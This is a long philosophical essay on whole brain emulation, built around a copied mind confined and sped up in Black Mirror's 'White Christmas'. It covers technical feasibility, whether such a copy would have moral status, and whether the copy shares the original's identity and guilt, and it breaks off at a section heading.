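# Copying a mind into an environment it cannot escape: moral status, endless punishment and unbounded harm

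## The case in question and the terms it needs

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for reproducing a particular brain in software, closely enough that the program thinks and behaves as that brain would have, and for the same internal reasons. Nobody has yet achieved it for a human or any other animal. If someone did, whoever controlled the computer could do things to the resulting mind that a living body rules out: duplicate it, pause it, run it far faster than life, or leave it in a virtual environment it could not escape. Whether the last of these could ever be justified depends on questions about punishment, personal identity and the moral status of artificial minds, and much of the relevant philosophy is older than computers.

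"White Christmas", a 2014 special of the British television series *Black Mirror*, contains a clear example. Joe Potter has killed his former fiancée's father and fled, leaving a small girl alone in the house. She froze to death after going out to look for help. To get a confession, the police use a digital clone of Joe, held in an egg-shaped device that the characters call a "cookie". The clone believes he has spent five years in a snowbound cabin with a man named Matt, who is drawing the story out of him in return for Matt's own freedom. The clone confesses, and the real Joe goes to jail. An officer then sets the clone's clock to 1,000 years per minute and leaves him in the house where the killing happened, with one Christmas song on repeat. Natalie Zutter's review, Reactor's *Technology is the Worst Gift in Black Mirror* (2014), gives the same rate.

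The real Joe is the *original*, the person whose brain was scanned. The Joe in the house is the *copy*, the emulation made from the scan. The *operator* is whoever controls the hardware the copy runs on, in this case the police. An *exit* is any way for the copy itself to end its confinement, leave it, or have other people review it. The episode shows no exit for Joe's copy, and when he smashes the radio, it reappears. An *inescapable environment* is a setting that offers the copy no exit.

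*Subjective time* is time as the copy lives through it, and at a constant speed it is simple to work out:

subjective time = clock time × speed of the emulation

A year has about 526,000 minutes, so at 1,000 years a minute the copy runs at roughly 526 million times normal speed. One day on the officer's clock is 1.44 million years for the copy, and a fifty-year sentence would pass in three seconds. A reader commenting on the Reactor review supposed that the police went home for Christmas and came back some 3,300 minutes later. That makes 3.3 million years for the copy and, by that reader's count, about 350 billion plays of the song.

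At constant speed the total grows linearly. It is finite on every date, but it has no ceiling for as long as the machine keeps running. A higher speed only makes the total reach any given amount sooner in clock time. This matters because machines break, and a fast enough computer can make confinement practically endless before it fails. If the hardware lasts twenty years, the copy serves twenty years at ordinary speed and about 10.5 billion years at the officer's setting.

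### Three versions of the question

The episode contains a second copy. Greta, a well-off woman, has a copy of herself installed to run her house because nobody else knows her preferences so exactly, down to how she likes her toast. The copy refuses the work. Matt, whose job is to train such copies, turns a dial so that weeks and then six months of empty time pass for her while he waits a minute or so, and she comes out desperate for anything to do. The six months pass about 260,000 times faster than real time, roughly one two-thousandth of the speed-up for Joe's copy. Nobody accuses Greta or her copy of anything, and Matt makes the copy suffer only to get her to work.

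This piece of television therefore raises at least two questions. If an operator confines a copy as a *punishment*, the defence has to be that somebody deserves it, which leaves open whether the copy is the right one to punish and whether any crime could deserve so much. An operator who confines an *innocent copy*, whether for labour, for information, as a threat against the original or for amusement, cannot appeal to desert. The defence must then rest on the benefit to other people or on some claim that the original was entitled to decide what happens to the copy.

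In a third version, which the episode doesn't include, a person has their brain scanned willingly, perhaps hoping to outlive their body, and then *loses control of the copy*, for example because the company holding the file fails or someone steals it. Nobody need have planned any harm when the copy was made, and we have to judge the risk the person took, partly on behalf of a mind that did not exist yet. The copy's environment can also be dangerous in two ways. A *hostile* environment is one that somebody has arranged to harm the copy. In an *uncontrolled* environment, nobody who cares about the copy's interests is supervising, and things could go badly for it through neglect alone.

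The same person can judge these versions differently. Someone who believes that murderers deserve to suffer might defend the first for a limited term but find the second monstrous. Someone with no views about what people deserve might still worry about the third when offered a place in a scanning programme.

### What an emulation would have to be

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches its target's outputs, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably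 invent one. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there isn't one.

The distinction matters to the police because a confession from an emulated Joe would draw on what the real Joe remembers, while one from a simulated Joe would be a plausible fabrication with no value as evidence. A chatbot trained on someone's messages is therefore not a copy in the sense needed here, even if that person's relatives find it convincing.

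Researchers would need three things to build an emulation. The first is a recording of each neuron's activity while the animal is alive, which shows how strongly and how fast the neuron responds. The second is a map of the brain's wiring, or *connectome*, which shows which neurons connect to each other and through how many synapses. The third is a working computer model that combines the wiring and activity data and is connected to a real or virtual body and surroundings, so that researchers can compare its behaviour with the animal's.

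Mapping a brain at this resolution begins after death. Technicians fix the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through the stack, and people correct the errors. If Joe were copied this way, he would not be alive to send to jail, and only the copy would remain. The episode assumes a scanner that can copy a person without killing him, which nobody has.

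*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, web edition, 2025) also defines a "minimal brain emulation", the least that a model must have to count as an emulation. It requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, a variety of cell types, neurons modelled at least as single points, and a time step fine enough for individual spikes. The report stresses that meeting this standard does not show that a model is accurate. The list also omits plasticity, the changes in connections through which brains learn, and Joe's case depends on it. A copy that could form no lasting memories might live through a million years of simulated time without ever remembering more than the last few moments.

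### How far off it is

The comparison below shows the scale of the problem. Its neuron counts and volumes come from the web edition, and the state of the maps comes from the full text. The costs come from the project's three-page summary, also titled *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Wiring map in 2025 | Estimated cost of an emulation project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
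| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | whole brain imaged, corrections under way | low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | complete | low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | largest block 1 mm³ | $1 billion or more |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | largest block about 1 mm³ | $10 billion or more |

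According to the summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. For humans, it gives a timeline of about a decade or more for an international coalition on the scale of CERN to form, but no date for the coalition to succeed. The $10 billion looks like only an initial cost, because a chart in the same summary puts a complete human wiring map alone at $100 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report a cost of roughly $100 per reconstructed neuron in recent zebrafish work, down from $16,500 for the roundworm *C. elegans* in the 1980s. At $100 per neuron, the human map would cost $8.6 trillion. In the summary's projection, the cost per neuron falls towards $1 by 2030.

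According to the paper, the field's main obstacle is a lack of data rather than a lack of money or computers. No research group has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The best coverage is about 80 per cent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half the nervous system in *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons. These recordings last minutes or hours, and most are too slow to catch individual spikes. Data on wiring and activity from the same individual are very rare. In mammals, it may be physically impossible to record from every cell because the brain is so large. Researchers would instead have to learn from small animals how structure determines function and then infer a human brain's activity from its anatomy, which no one yet knows how to do. Experts also disagree about whether a model needs only wiring and cell types or must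 also include hormones, glial cells or individual molecules.

Joe's thousand years a minute would be harder still. The web edition estimates that a human-scale model would need about 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second. If that is enough to run a mind at ordinary speed, Joe's speed would need around 5 × 10²⁷. Adding machines would not be enough on its own, because the connections between machines are already a main bottleneck. These figures are rough. For the mouse, the full text gives about 0.1 petaflops and the web edition gives 5 to 10. Even so, the speed is the least believable part of the story, though much lower speeds would still fit several lifetimes into a weekend.

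### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026 it briefly looked as though an animal had been uploaded for the first time. Eon Systems, a start-up that eventually wants to emulate human brains, published a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, cleaning itself and eating, beside a flickering image of a fly's brain. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, then posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026), the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

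Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. The team explain that they combined components other groups had already published. The brain is a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, with about 140,000 simplified neurons wired according to the fly connectome. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world switch on sensory neurons, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program reads the activity of a handful of the fly's thousand or so descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body. These signals steer controllers already trained to imitate a fly's movements. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. They call the activity of the visual system "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does, and they say that learning,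 hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) made the sharpest criticism, within about two weeks. Because the body already knows how to walk and groom, a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. The brain model may be doing something interesting, but we cannot tell from the demonstration whether it is. Andregg answered that uploading comes in levels. The essay replies that by that standard Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon used it, and so is any model that uses anatomical wiring data. The word "upload" would then lose its distinctive meaning, and researchers would have no clear way to explain how far off a true upload still is.

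The brain model deserves more respect than the video. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026), only the layout of the connections and the number of contacts come from measurement. Another program predicted the chemical type of each synapse, and every neuron has the same threshold and time constants. Shiu's group nonetheless used the model to predict which cells would make a fly extend its proboscis, then switched those cells on in living flies. Only some of the predictions held, which makes it a real test. Shiu also belongs to Eon's team, holds equity in the company and co-wrote the 2025 report, so the field's most optimistic and most careful documents are not fully independent.

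Better maps followed within months. A paper published in *Nature* on 8 June presented a map connecting the fly's brain to its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* (2026), local circuits in the relevant body parts often control the fly's behaviour, with no single command centre in the brain. If something similar is true of people, a scan of the brain alone might leave out part of what makes a person act as they do. On 3 September a second team published a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* (2026).

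Hobbyists soon made demonstrations in which the male map appeared to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the one that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, conceded that it was overtrained on a single track and made little use of vision. The map still lacks the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. Some onlookers had worried that people were torturing a virtual fly, and Mineault told them that nobody has uploaded a fly and that these virtual brains are not conscious. The missing measurements support his claim about uploading, but showing that the virtual brains are not conscious also requires a theory of consciousness.

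A human copy, then, is not close, and no published result gives a date for one. We can still ask what the maker and operator of such a copy would owe it if one could be made. Technical forecasts affect how urgent that question is, but not its answer. The question also assumes that the running copy is someone to whom a person can owe anything, and some philosophers doubt that software could ever be conscious.

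## Whether a running copy of a mind has moral status

A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog because the dog has moral status, but smashing a stone is wrong only if somebody else minds. If Joe's copy has no moral status, the officer who left it running did it no wrong and only wasted some electricity. If it has the same status as Joe, the officer may have put one person through more suffering than anyone has ever endured.

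### The argument from no relevant difference

Schwitzgebel and Garza's *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) argues that some possible AIs deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings do, where "AI" means something with human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering. The first premise is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. The second is that some possible AIs differ from human beings in no relevant respect.

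Two beings can differ in moral status only if they differ in some relevant way, and this is hard to deny without making ethics arbitrary. The same principle explains why skin colour and birthplace can't lower a person's status. The main dispute is whether an AI could match us in every relevant way, which depends on what is relevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties count directly. Psychological properties include abilities, such as reasoning, and conscious experiences, such as pain, while social properties include being someone's parent or fellow citizen. What a being is made of counts only if it affects one of these properties. Both Kantians, who care most about rational capacities, and utilitarians, who care most about pleasure and pain, could accept this.

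In support, they say that every influential modern secular theory of moral status fits the pattern, and that thoughtful science fiction, including "White Christmas", leads its audience to the same view. The appeal to fiction is weak because an actor plays Joe's copy, and viewers would pity the character whether or not a real emulation could feel anything. They describe a similar reaction themselves. After watching ASIMO, a cute Honda robot, perform at Disneyland, Schwitzgebel thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it, although he assumes it has no more feeling than a laptop.

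They conclude only that *some* possible AIs have human-like status, and they leave open which. To extend this conclusion to Joe's copy, we need the stronger premise that an emulation of Joe differs from Joe in no relevant respect. Much of that premise is true by definition, so an emulation can differ from Joe far less than a chatbot can. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the emulation has any experiences.

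Their other argument has the same gap. If surgeons replace a damaged part of a woman's brain with an artificial part that contributes identically to her psychology, she keeps her rights, just as she would with an artificial leg. If they repeat this until nothing biological is left, the result is an artificial being with human rights. The argument requires the artificial parts to contribute identically to her consciousness too, so anyone who thinks silicon can't feel will deny that such parts could exist.

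Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss this doubt as the objection from psychological difference. Critics of machine minds have suggested that a machine would necessarily lack consciousness (an idea adapted from John Searle), free will (from Ada Lovelace) or insight (from Roger Penrose). Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that none of these three ruled out every artificial mind. Searle saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't understand Chinese, Lovelace was writing about Charles Babbage's analytical engine, and Penrose thought that we might one day find out what makes us conscious and then build it. This shows that some possible AI might match us, but it gives little reason to think that Joe's copy would. Searle objected that a classical computer program only manipulates symbols by formal rules, and a digital computer would run an emulation this way. The artificial minds that escape his objection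 might all be biological ones grown in a vat.

According to the objection from duplicability, harming an AI matters less because another copy can take its place. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that an AI could be as unique and fragile as a human. They accept that duplication would sometimes matter. If one being splits into five and one of the five dies ten minutes later, that seems less of a tragedy than the death of someone who never split. But this example is about death, and having duplicates doesn't lessen pain. Even if the police hold ten backups of Joe's copy, the one in the house still hears the song just as often. Schwitzgebel and Garza also mention Christopher Grau's suggestion that duplicable AIs might have a weaker sense of the boundaries between selves, which could make it more acceptable to sacrifice one for another. A copy of a human would start out with an ordinary human sense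 of self, so an operator couldn't use this excuse.

The objection from otherness is that we owe most to members of our own circle, or to those who share some sort of social contract with us, and that AIs are outsiders. Schwitzgebel and Garza ask us to imagine a society where some people have artificial brains and neither they nor their friends know it. Demoting these people once the truth came out would be "a cruel moral mistake". Joe's copy remembers being one of us and thinks he still is, so he is hard to class as an outsider. But the people in the thought experiment have friends and a place in society, while the copy has only Matt and later nobody. Still, status can't depend on current relationships, because then an operator could lower a copy's status just by isolating it, and a prison governor could do the same to a man in solitary confinement.

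They are also unconvinced by the claim that a created being has no grounds for complaint because it owes its existence to its maker. Of these objections, only the one about consciousness leaves real doubt about whether Joe's copy has moral status.

### Whether computation is enough for experience

*Computational functionalism* is the view that some kinds of computation are sufficient for consciousness, whatever hardware runs them. If it is true, a good enough emulation of Joe is conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a well-known argument for this kind of view in 1995. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips, each of which responds to every input exactly as its neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. It is hard to believe that a single chip could switch off their consciousness, or that their consciousness could fade away while they go on describing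 a sunset as before.

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues that virtual worlds can be genuine realities, and that a simulated person in one could be conscious. People sometimes object that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. The reply is that it would be wet for somebody inside the simulation, though not for us outside it. If that is correct, the song and the snow really happen to Joe's copy.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks this reply assumes what it needs to prove, that there is anybody inside to get wet. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Computation in the standard sense, due to Alan Turing, depends on the order of the steps and not on how long each one takes, but he argues that fine timing, electromagnetic fields and freely diffusing chemicals may all matter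 to a brain. Nitric oxide, for example, passes straight through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also appear to fire partly to stop harmful chemicals from building up, so a spike that looks like a signal may also be part of the cell's upkeep. If chips can't match all this, the person with the replacement brain would begin to act differently, and the assumption that Chalmers's argument starts from would be false.

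Seth also argues that even an exact simulation might lack experience, just as a computer simulation of rain doesn't make anything wet. Simulating something is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if that thing consists entirely of computation, and functionalists and their critics disagree about whether consciousness does.

Seth's positive proposal ties consciousness to staying alive. On the theory he favours, the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals and corrects its errors. Some of these predictions concern the inside of the body and serve mainly to keep it alive. Seth thinks that emotions, which feel good or bad, arise from this kind of regulation. Single cells also keep themselves alive, by continually rebuilding their own parts. A computer doesn't rebuild itself, and engineers deliberately keep its software separate from its hardware. On this view, a conscious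 machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though perhaps not made of carbon. Seth acknowledges that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

Much of Seth's article is about systems such as chatbots, which people readily take to be conscious because they are good with words. The claim that chips can't do what neurons do also implies that emulating a brain on ordinary computers will fail, or will need far more biological detail than a wiring map. *Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of creating emulated minds, quotes a list by Anders Sandberg of what the project depends on, including functionalism, "non-organicism" and "scale separation". Scale separation means that a model can ignore the finest details without losing anything important. Seth questions all three. If engineers did produce a copy that remembered the killing and reacted as Joe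 would, they would have good evidence of scale separation, but they would still have no answer to someone who thinks that the copy does all this without feeling anything.

The rainstorm comparison, however, applies fully to an emulation. Seth directs it at simulations of the brain's mechanisms "whether exactly or approximately", so a more accurate scan wouldn't avoid the objection. But it will only persuade people who already think consciousness is more like rain than arithmetic. A contributor to the discussion at *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth accepts that computing is a special case, so the question is still whether consciousness is a form of computing.

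Other critics question whether consciousness requires life. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a simulated metabolism differs physically from a real one, but that this alone doesn't show that consciousness needs a real one. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner calls the view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness but adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that it is often unclear which property computers are supposed to lack, or why it matters. Seth has given good reasons not to assume that an emulation would be conscious, but they don't make it nearly certain enough that Joe's copy isn't conscious to justify leaving it in the house.

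His point about timing also matters for what the officer's dial does to the copy. If only the order of the steps matters, running the copy faster doesn't change its experience, as the usual calculations of subjective time assume. If physical timing matters too, speeding up the machine might change the experience or end it.

One can also deny that an emulation is conscious without giving life any special role. According to integrated information theory, consciousness belongs to physical systems whose parts have the right kind of causal power over one another. *Consciousness*, an article that sets out the theory's implications, compares a simulated brain with a simulated star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. On this theory, whether a machine is conscious depends on its physical structure, and Seth notes that a network with the right physical feedback connections would be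 conscious to some degree, whatever its material. So if the police moved Joe's copy from an ordinary computer to chips with brain-like wiring, the copy might become conscious, even though it would give the same answers as before. People who hope to be revived through emulation disagree about what it requires. According to *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for preserving and reviving humans, some are content with copying the brain's computations, while others think that an emulation would need the brain's actual causal interactions and perhaps special hardware.

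### Whether anything that can be reset is a person

Taylor Belrose, a former researcher on the inner workings of AI systems, objects to granting any software moral status. In *AIs are not people*, Belrose (2026) argues that AI can never be conscious or have moral status, however intelligent it becomes, because people can copy, reset and repeat it endlessly. Living things gain and lose experiences irreversibly, which Belrose sees as what life and consciousness are about.

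The description fits an emulation as well as it fits a chatbot. Matt can change the speed of Greta's copy at will, and with a saved file he could presumably restart her from the beginning. It is less clear why this would make her incapable of suffering. Suppose that a kidnapper tortured a man and then used some future technique to return his brain and body to exactly their earlier state. The man would still have been in agony during the torture. Belrose could answer that no such technique is possible for creatures like us. That may be true, but it would show only that our lives are irreversible, without explaining why a being's life must be irreversible for it to feel pain.

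Belrose also argues that what a thing is can depend on its history. A perfect copy of a dollar bill is a counterfeit, and we can't tell self-defence from murder without knowing what came before. Organisms organise themselves as they grow, whereas manufacturers impose designs on computers from outside. That contrast is clear enough for a language model or a factory robot, but an emulation falls somewhere in between, because engineers design the scanner and the computer but the pattern they copy developed over a lifetime in a living brain. We might still call the emulation a counterfeit Joe, and that could well affect whether it is entitled to Joe's savings. But the comparison with money doesn't settle whether the emulation can feel pain, since a toothache doesn't have to be issued by the right authority to be real, as a banknote does.

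The essay also warns that if we treat AIs as people, they will replace us, because they can be copied as easily as files and could live more cheaply than humans. This might be a good reason not to create digital minds, but it has no bearing on whether an existing one can suffer.

### Personhood without feeling

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, think that a copy could matter morally even if it can't feel. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person, in questions of political justice, is anyone with two "moral powers": the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, roughly a view of what is worth pursuing in life. They argue that a being could have both powers without having experiences, and that it would then be a person, able to make valid claims on others in its own right.

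Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have in mind AI agents built on language models. They don't think today's systems have the two powers, and they expect that engineers would have to build them in deliberately. An emulation wouldn't need this step, because the copy would reason from whatever sense of justice and aims in life Joe already had. They also require the powers to persist, because Rawls attributes them to people over a complete life. On their account, a language model that runs for a few minutes might be sentient, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. The same problem might arise for a copy that the police wiped after an hour's questioning, or for one that could not form new memories. Joe's copy has ample time, since it is left running over Christmas with his memory intact.

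If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, the officer could be wronging someone even if Seth is correct about consciousness and the copy does not suffer. The wrong would presumably lie in denying a hearing to a being that understands justice and a chance to act to a being with plans. How serious that is remains unclear. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively conclude that we should accept artificial persons but rethink what we would owe them, rather than simply give them the rights that humans have, because they would differ so much from us in how they continue to exist and why they cooperate. So the theory gives a reason against confining an unfeeling copy, but it doesn't show that a million empty years would be as bad for that copy as for one who feels them.

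### When a program only replays pain

Someone who is sure that an emulation can suffer still has to decide what counts as running one. A five-step puzzle illustrates the problem.

In the first case, the kidnapper tortures the man and then restores him to his earlier state. In the second, the kidnapper only scans the man's brain and has a computer calculate ten seconds of its response to torture, over and over. If somebody connected a loudspeaker to the right simulated neurons, we would hear screaming. In the third, the computer has saved every moment of this run to disk and now loads the saved states into memory one after another, each overwriting the last, without calculating anything. The fourth case is the same, except that the kidnapper has encrypted the saved states and lost the key. In the fifth, he has encrypted them with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data, so the stored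 states look exactly like random noise.

Torturing the man is clearly wrong, and writing random noise to a computer's memory is clearly harmless. Each change between these two cases looks like a technicality, so it is unclear which one makes the act stop being wrong.

The theories of consciousness put the line in different places:

| View | Torture of the living man | Calculated run | Playback from disk | Encrypted playback |
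|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological naturalism | pain | probably none | none | none |
| Integrated information theory | pain | none on an ordinary computer | none | none |
| Functionalism, if each state must cause the next | pain | pain | none | none |
| Functionalism, if the sequence of states is enough | pain | pain | pain | no clear place to stop |

Biological naturalists and integrated information theorists can deny consciousness as soon as the man's own brain is no longer involved. Functionalists have a harder task, because they must explain how a calculated run differs from playback. Their best answer is that each state of the emulated brain causes the next during a calculated run, while in playback the disk supplies every state and none causes another. If someone loosened the virtual ropes halfway through the calculated run, the emulation would feel the difference, whereas the recording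 would continue unchanged.

This answer implies that unused instructions could make the difference between agony and no experience, which seems strange. If nobody touches the ropes, the computer's memory goes through the same states in the same order in both cases, and the program never uses its instructions for handling loose ropes. A functionalist can reply that the difference is in what actually happens, since only in the calculated run does one brain state produce another. This reply is reasonable, but it makes consciousness depend on how a machine gets from one state to the next. If a functionalist accepts that, the integrated information theorist's interest in hardware seems less odd.

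The view that the sequence alone is enough has a worse problem. Encryption is just another storage format, so on this view the encrypted playback should also involve pain. But with a one-time pad, a different key would decrypt the same bytes into ten seconds of the man asleep, or into anything else of the same length. Anyone who finds pain in those bytes must therefore find pain, and every other experience, in almost any random data.

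Some of the horror of the playback cases also comes from how the recording was made. A computer had to calculate the torture at least once, and a functionalist would say the victim suffered then. Playing the recording back would be more like watching film of a real crime. Running the calculation again differs from playing the recording, and philosophers disagree about whether two identical runs contain twice as much experience as one.

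Losing the key doesn't always make a case harmless, either. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. In an emulation run this way, each state would still produce the next, so a functionalist should treat it like an ordinary calculated run. If the operator then lost the key, nobody outside could tell what was happening to the copy or talk to it.

### Acting without an answer

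Experts who work on the question lean towards thinking that software could be conscious. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a "digital mind" as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as great as a human's.

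The median respondent gave a 90 per cent probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent that someone will eventually create one. Brain simulations received the highest median probability of being able, in principle, to have experiences, at 88 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for machine learning systems such as language models. But the median probability that the first digital mind will be a brain simulation was 15 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a machine learning system. Several respondents pointed to the poor record of large brain simulation projects.

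Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital minds research groups and warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50 per cent among the digital minds researchers and 15 per cent among the seven forecasters. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Caviola and Saad cite, functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness among philosophers of mind, but only 36 per cent of them accepted it or leaned towards it. The 88 per cent figure is for the claim that *some* brain simulation could have experiences, and a given emulation might leave out whatever experience depends on. Most respondents also doubted that a system without experience could have welfare. This is some evidence against the idea that we could harm a person who feels nothing, although Caviola and Saad suspect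 that many respondents didn't know the arguments for that idea.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes that, while the moral status of emulations is uncertain, we should treat an emulation as having the mental properties of its original. He applies this to virtual animals, so an emulated mouse would get the consideration we owe to a mouse. By the same reasoning, we should treat Joe's copy as someone who suffers as Joe would.

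The main argument for such a rule is that torturing a program that feels is a much worse mistake than wasting some effort on kindness to one that doesn't. Joe's copy lives through 1.44 million years a day, so someone who sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it feels anything should still expect about 1,440 years of misery for each day the machine runs. One can object to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms, but few of the people in Caviola and Saad's survey would put the probability anywhere near that low.

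The rule has drawbacks. Scientists would lose much of their freedom to do things to an emulated mouse that they wouldn't do to a live one, which is part of the appeal of emulating it. The rule could also lead us to neglect people. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot and a human stranger falling overboard together. A passenger who wrongly thinks the robot can suffer rescues it, and the human drowns. Seth similarly fears that concern for unconscious machines will take attention and resources away from people and animals who need them. These losses are greatest when we have to choose whom to rescue or what to fund. The police in "White Christmas" could follow the rule without making such a choice, by switching off the machine or at least the song.

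Early emulations would raise a further problem because they would be inaccurate. Eon's virtual fly has almost no hunger or learning, so treating it exactly like a fly would credit it with states that its makers left out. Conversely, a botched copy of a human might be in some kind of distress that the original never felt, and we could not predict this by analogy with the original. Schwitzgebel and Garza go further and advise against making AIs whose moral status is unclear. On present knowledge, that would rule out human emulations.

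Sandberg's precaution is also not evidence that the copy feels pain. Even a small chance that it does is a strong reason not to hurt it, but someone deciding whether to let technicians slice up their brain, in the hope of waking up as the copy, needs far better odds. The rule doesn't forbid confinement as such. The police may lock Joe up for what he did, but whether the rule lets them lock up his copy too depends on whether the copy is guilty of anything.

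## Whether the copy inherits the original's consent and guilt

Joe's copy remembers the killing, but Joe's body carried it out before the copy existed. Greta's copy presumably remembers ordering a copy. If a copy is the same person as its original, the guilt and the agreement are its own. If it is somebody new, the police are punishing a man for something he only seems to remember, and Greta has decided how another person will live without that person's consent. Theories of personal identity differ on whether a copy is the same person, and on some of them the answer depends on whether the original survived the scan.

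### Who wakes up after a scan

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that a person goes wherever their consciousness goes. If a man's little finger were cut off and his consciousness stayed with it, Locke thought, he would be the finger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, Locke also based accountability on consciousness, so we may hold people responsible only for the actions of a self to whom their present consciousness extends.

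Modern *psychological* theories base identity on continuity instead, meaning overlapping chains of memory, character and intention. *Does Division Multiply Desert?* (Pummer, 2014) gives the standard version, on which a later person is the same as an earlier one if and only if the later one is *uniquely* psychologically continuous with the earlier. The continuity must be unique because one person can't be identical to two different people. So if the scan destroys Joe's brain and the police start one copy, that copy is Joe, but if they start two, neither is. Taken literally, the rule also implies that if Joe survives the scan, the man in the cell stops being Joe as soon as the copy starts running, which is very hard to believe.

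Physical theories tie a person to a body, a brain or a living organism. On most of these theories, the man in the cell is Joe, the copy is somebody new, and a destructive scan kills Joe. One objection is that bodies replace their matter anyway. The philosopher Galen Strawson, in *Is R2-D2 a person?* (London Review of Books), notes that a brain may share almost no matter with the same brain six months earlier, and asks why a faster replacement should be fatal. A defender can answer that an organism remains the same living thing as it renews its own parts, whereas a destructive scan leaves a dead organism and a running computer.

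Robert Nozick's *closest continuer* theory is meant to keep what is attractive in both. A later being is the same person as an earlier one if it has the closest connection to that person, the connection is close enough, and there is no tie. Joe in his cell has the same brain as well as the same memories, so he is a closer continuer than the copy. If the scan had killed him, the copy would have been the closest continuer. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, adopts this theory and concludes that people could survive destructive uploading and gradual neuron-by-neuron replacement. He suggests that scanning a brain and leaving it intact is arguably duplication rather than uploading.

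Awkwardly, whether the copy is Joe depends on what happened to another man in another room. The British philosopher Derek Parfit instead concluded from such cases that identity isn't what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons put each half of someone's brain into a new body, and either half alone would have been enough for survival. If both operations succeed, the patient can't be both of the resulting people, but a double success can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit argued that each of them has everything that matters in ordinary survival. David Lewis described the same case as two people who share a single body until the operation. On his account, if a copy of Joe counts as a branch of this kind, two murderers shared Joe's body before the copy was made.

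| View | Joe survives, one copy runs | Scan kills Joe, one copy runs | Scan kills Joe, two copies run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique psychological continuity | strictly, neither is Joe | the copy is Joe | neither is Joe |
| Physical continuity | only the man in the cell is Joe | Joe is dead | Joe is dead |
| Closest continuer | only the man in the cell is Joe | the copy is Joe, if mental links are enough | neither is Joe, because they tie |
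| Lewis's overlapping people | there were two people all along | the copy is Joe | there were two people all along |
| Parfit | both keep what matters | the copy keeps what matters | both keep what matters |

### Agreements the copy remembers making

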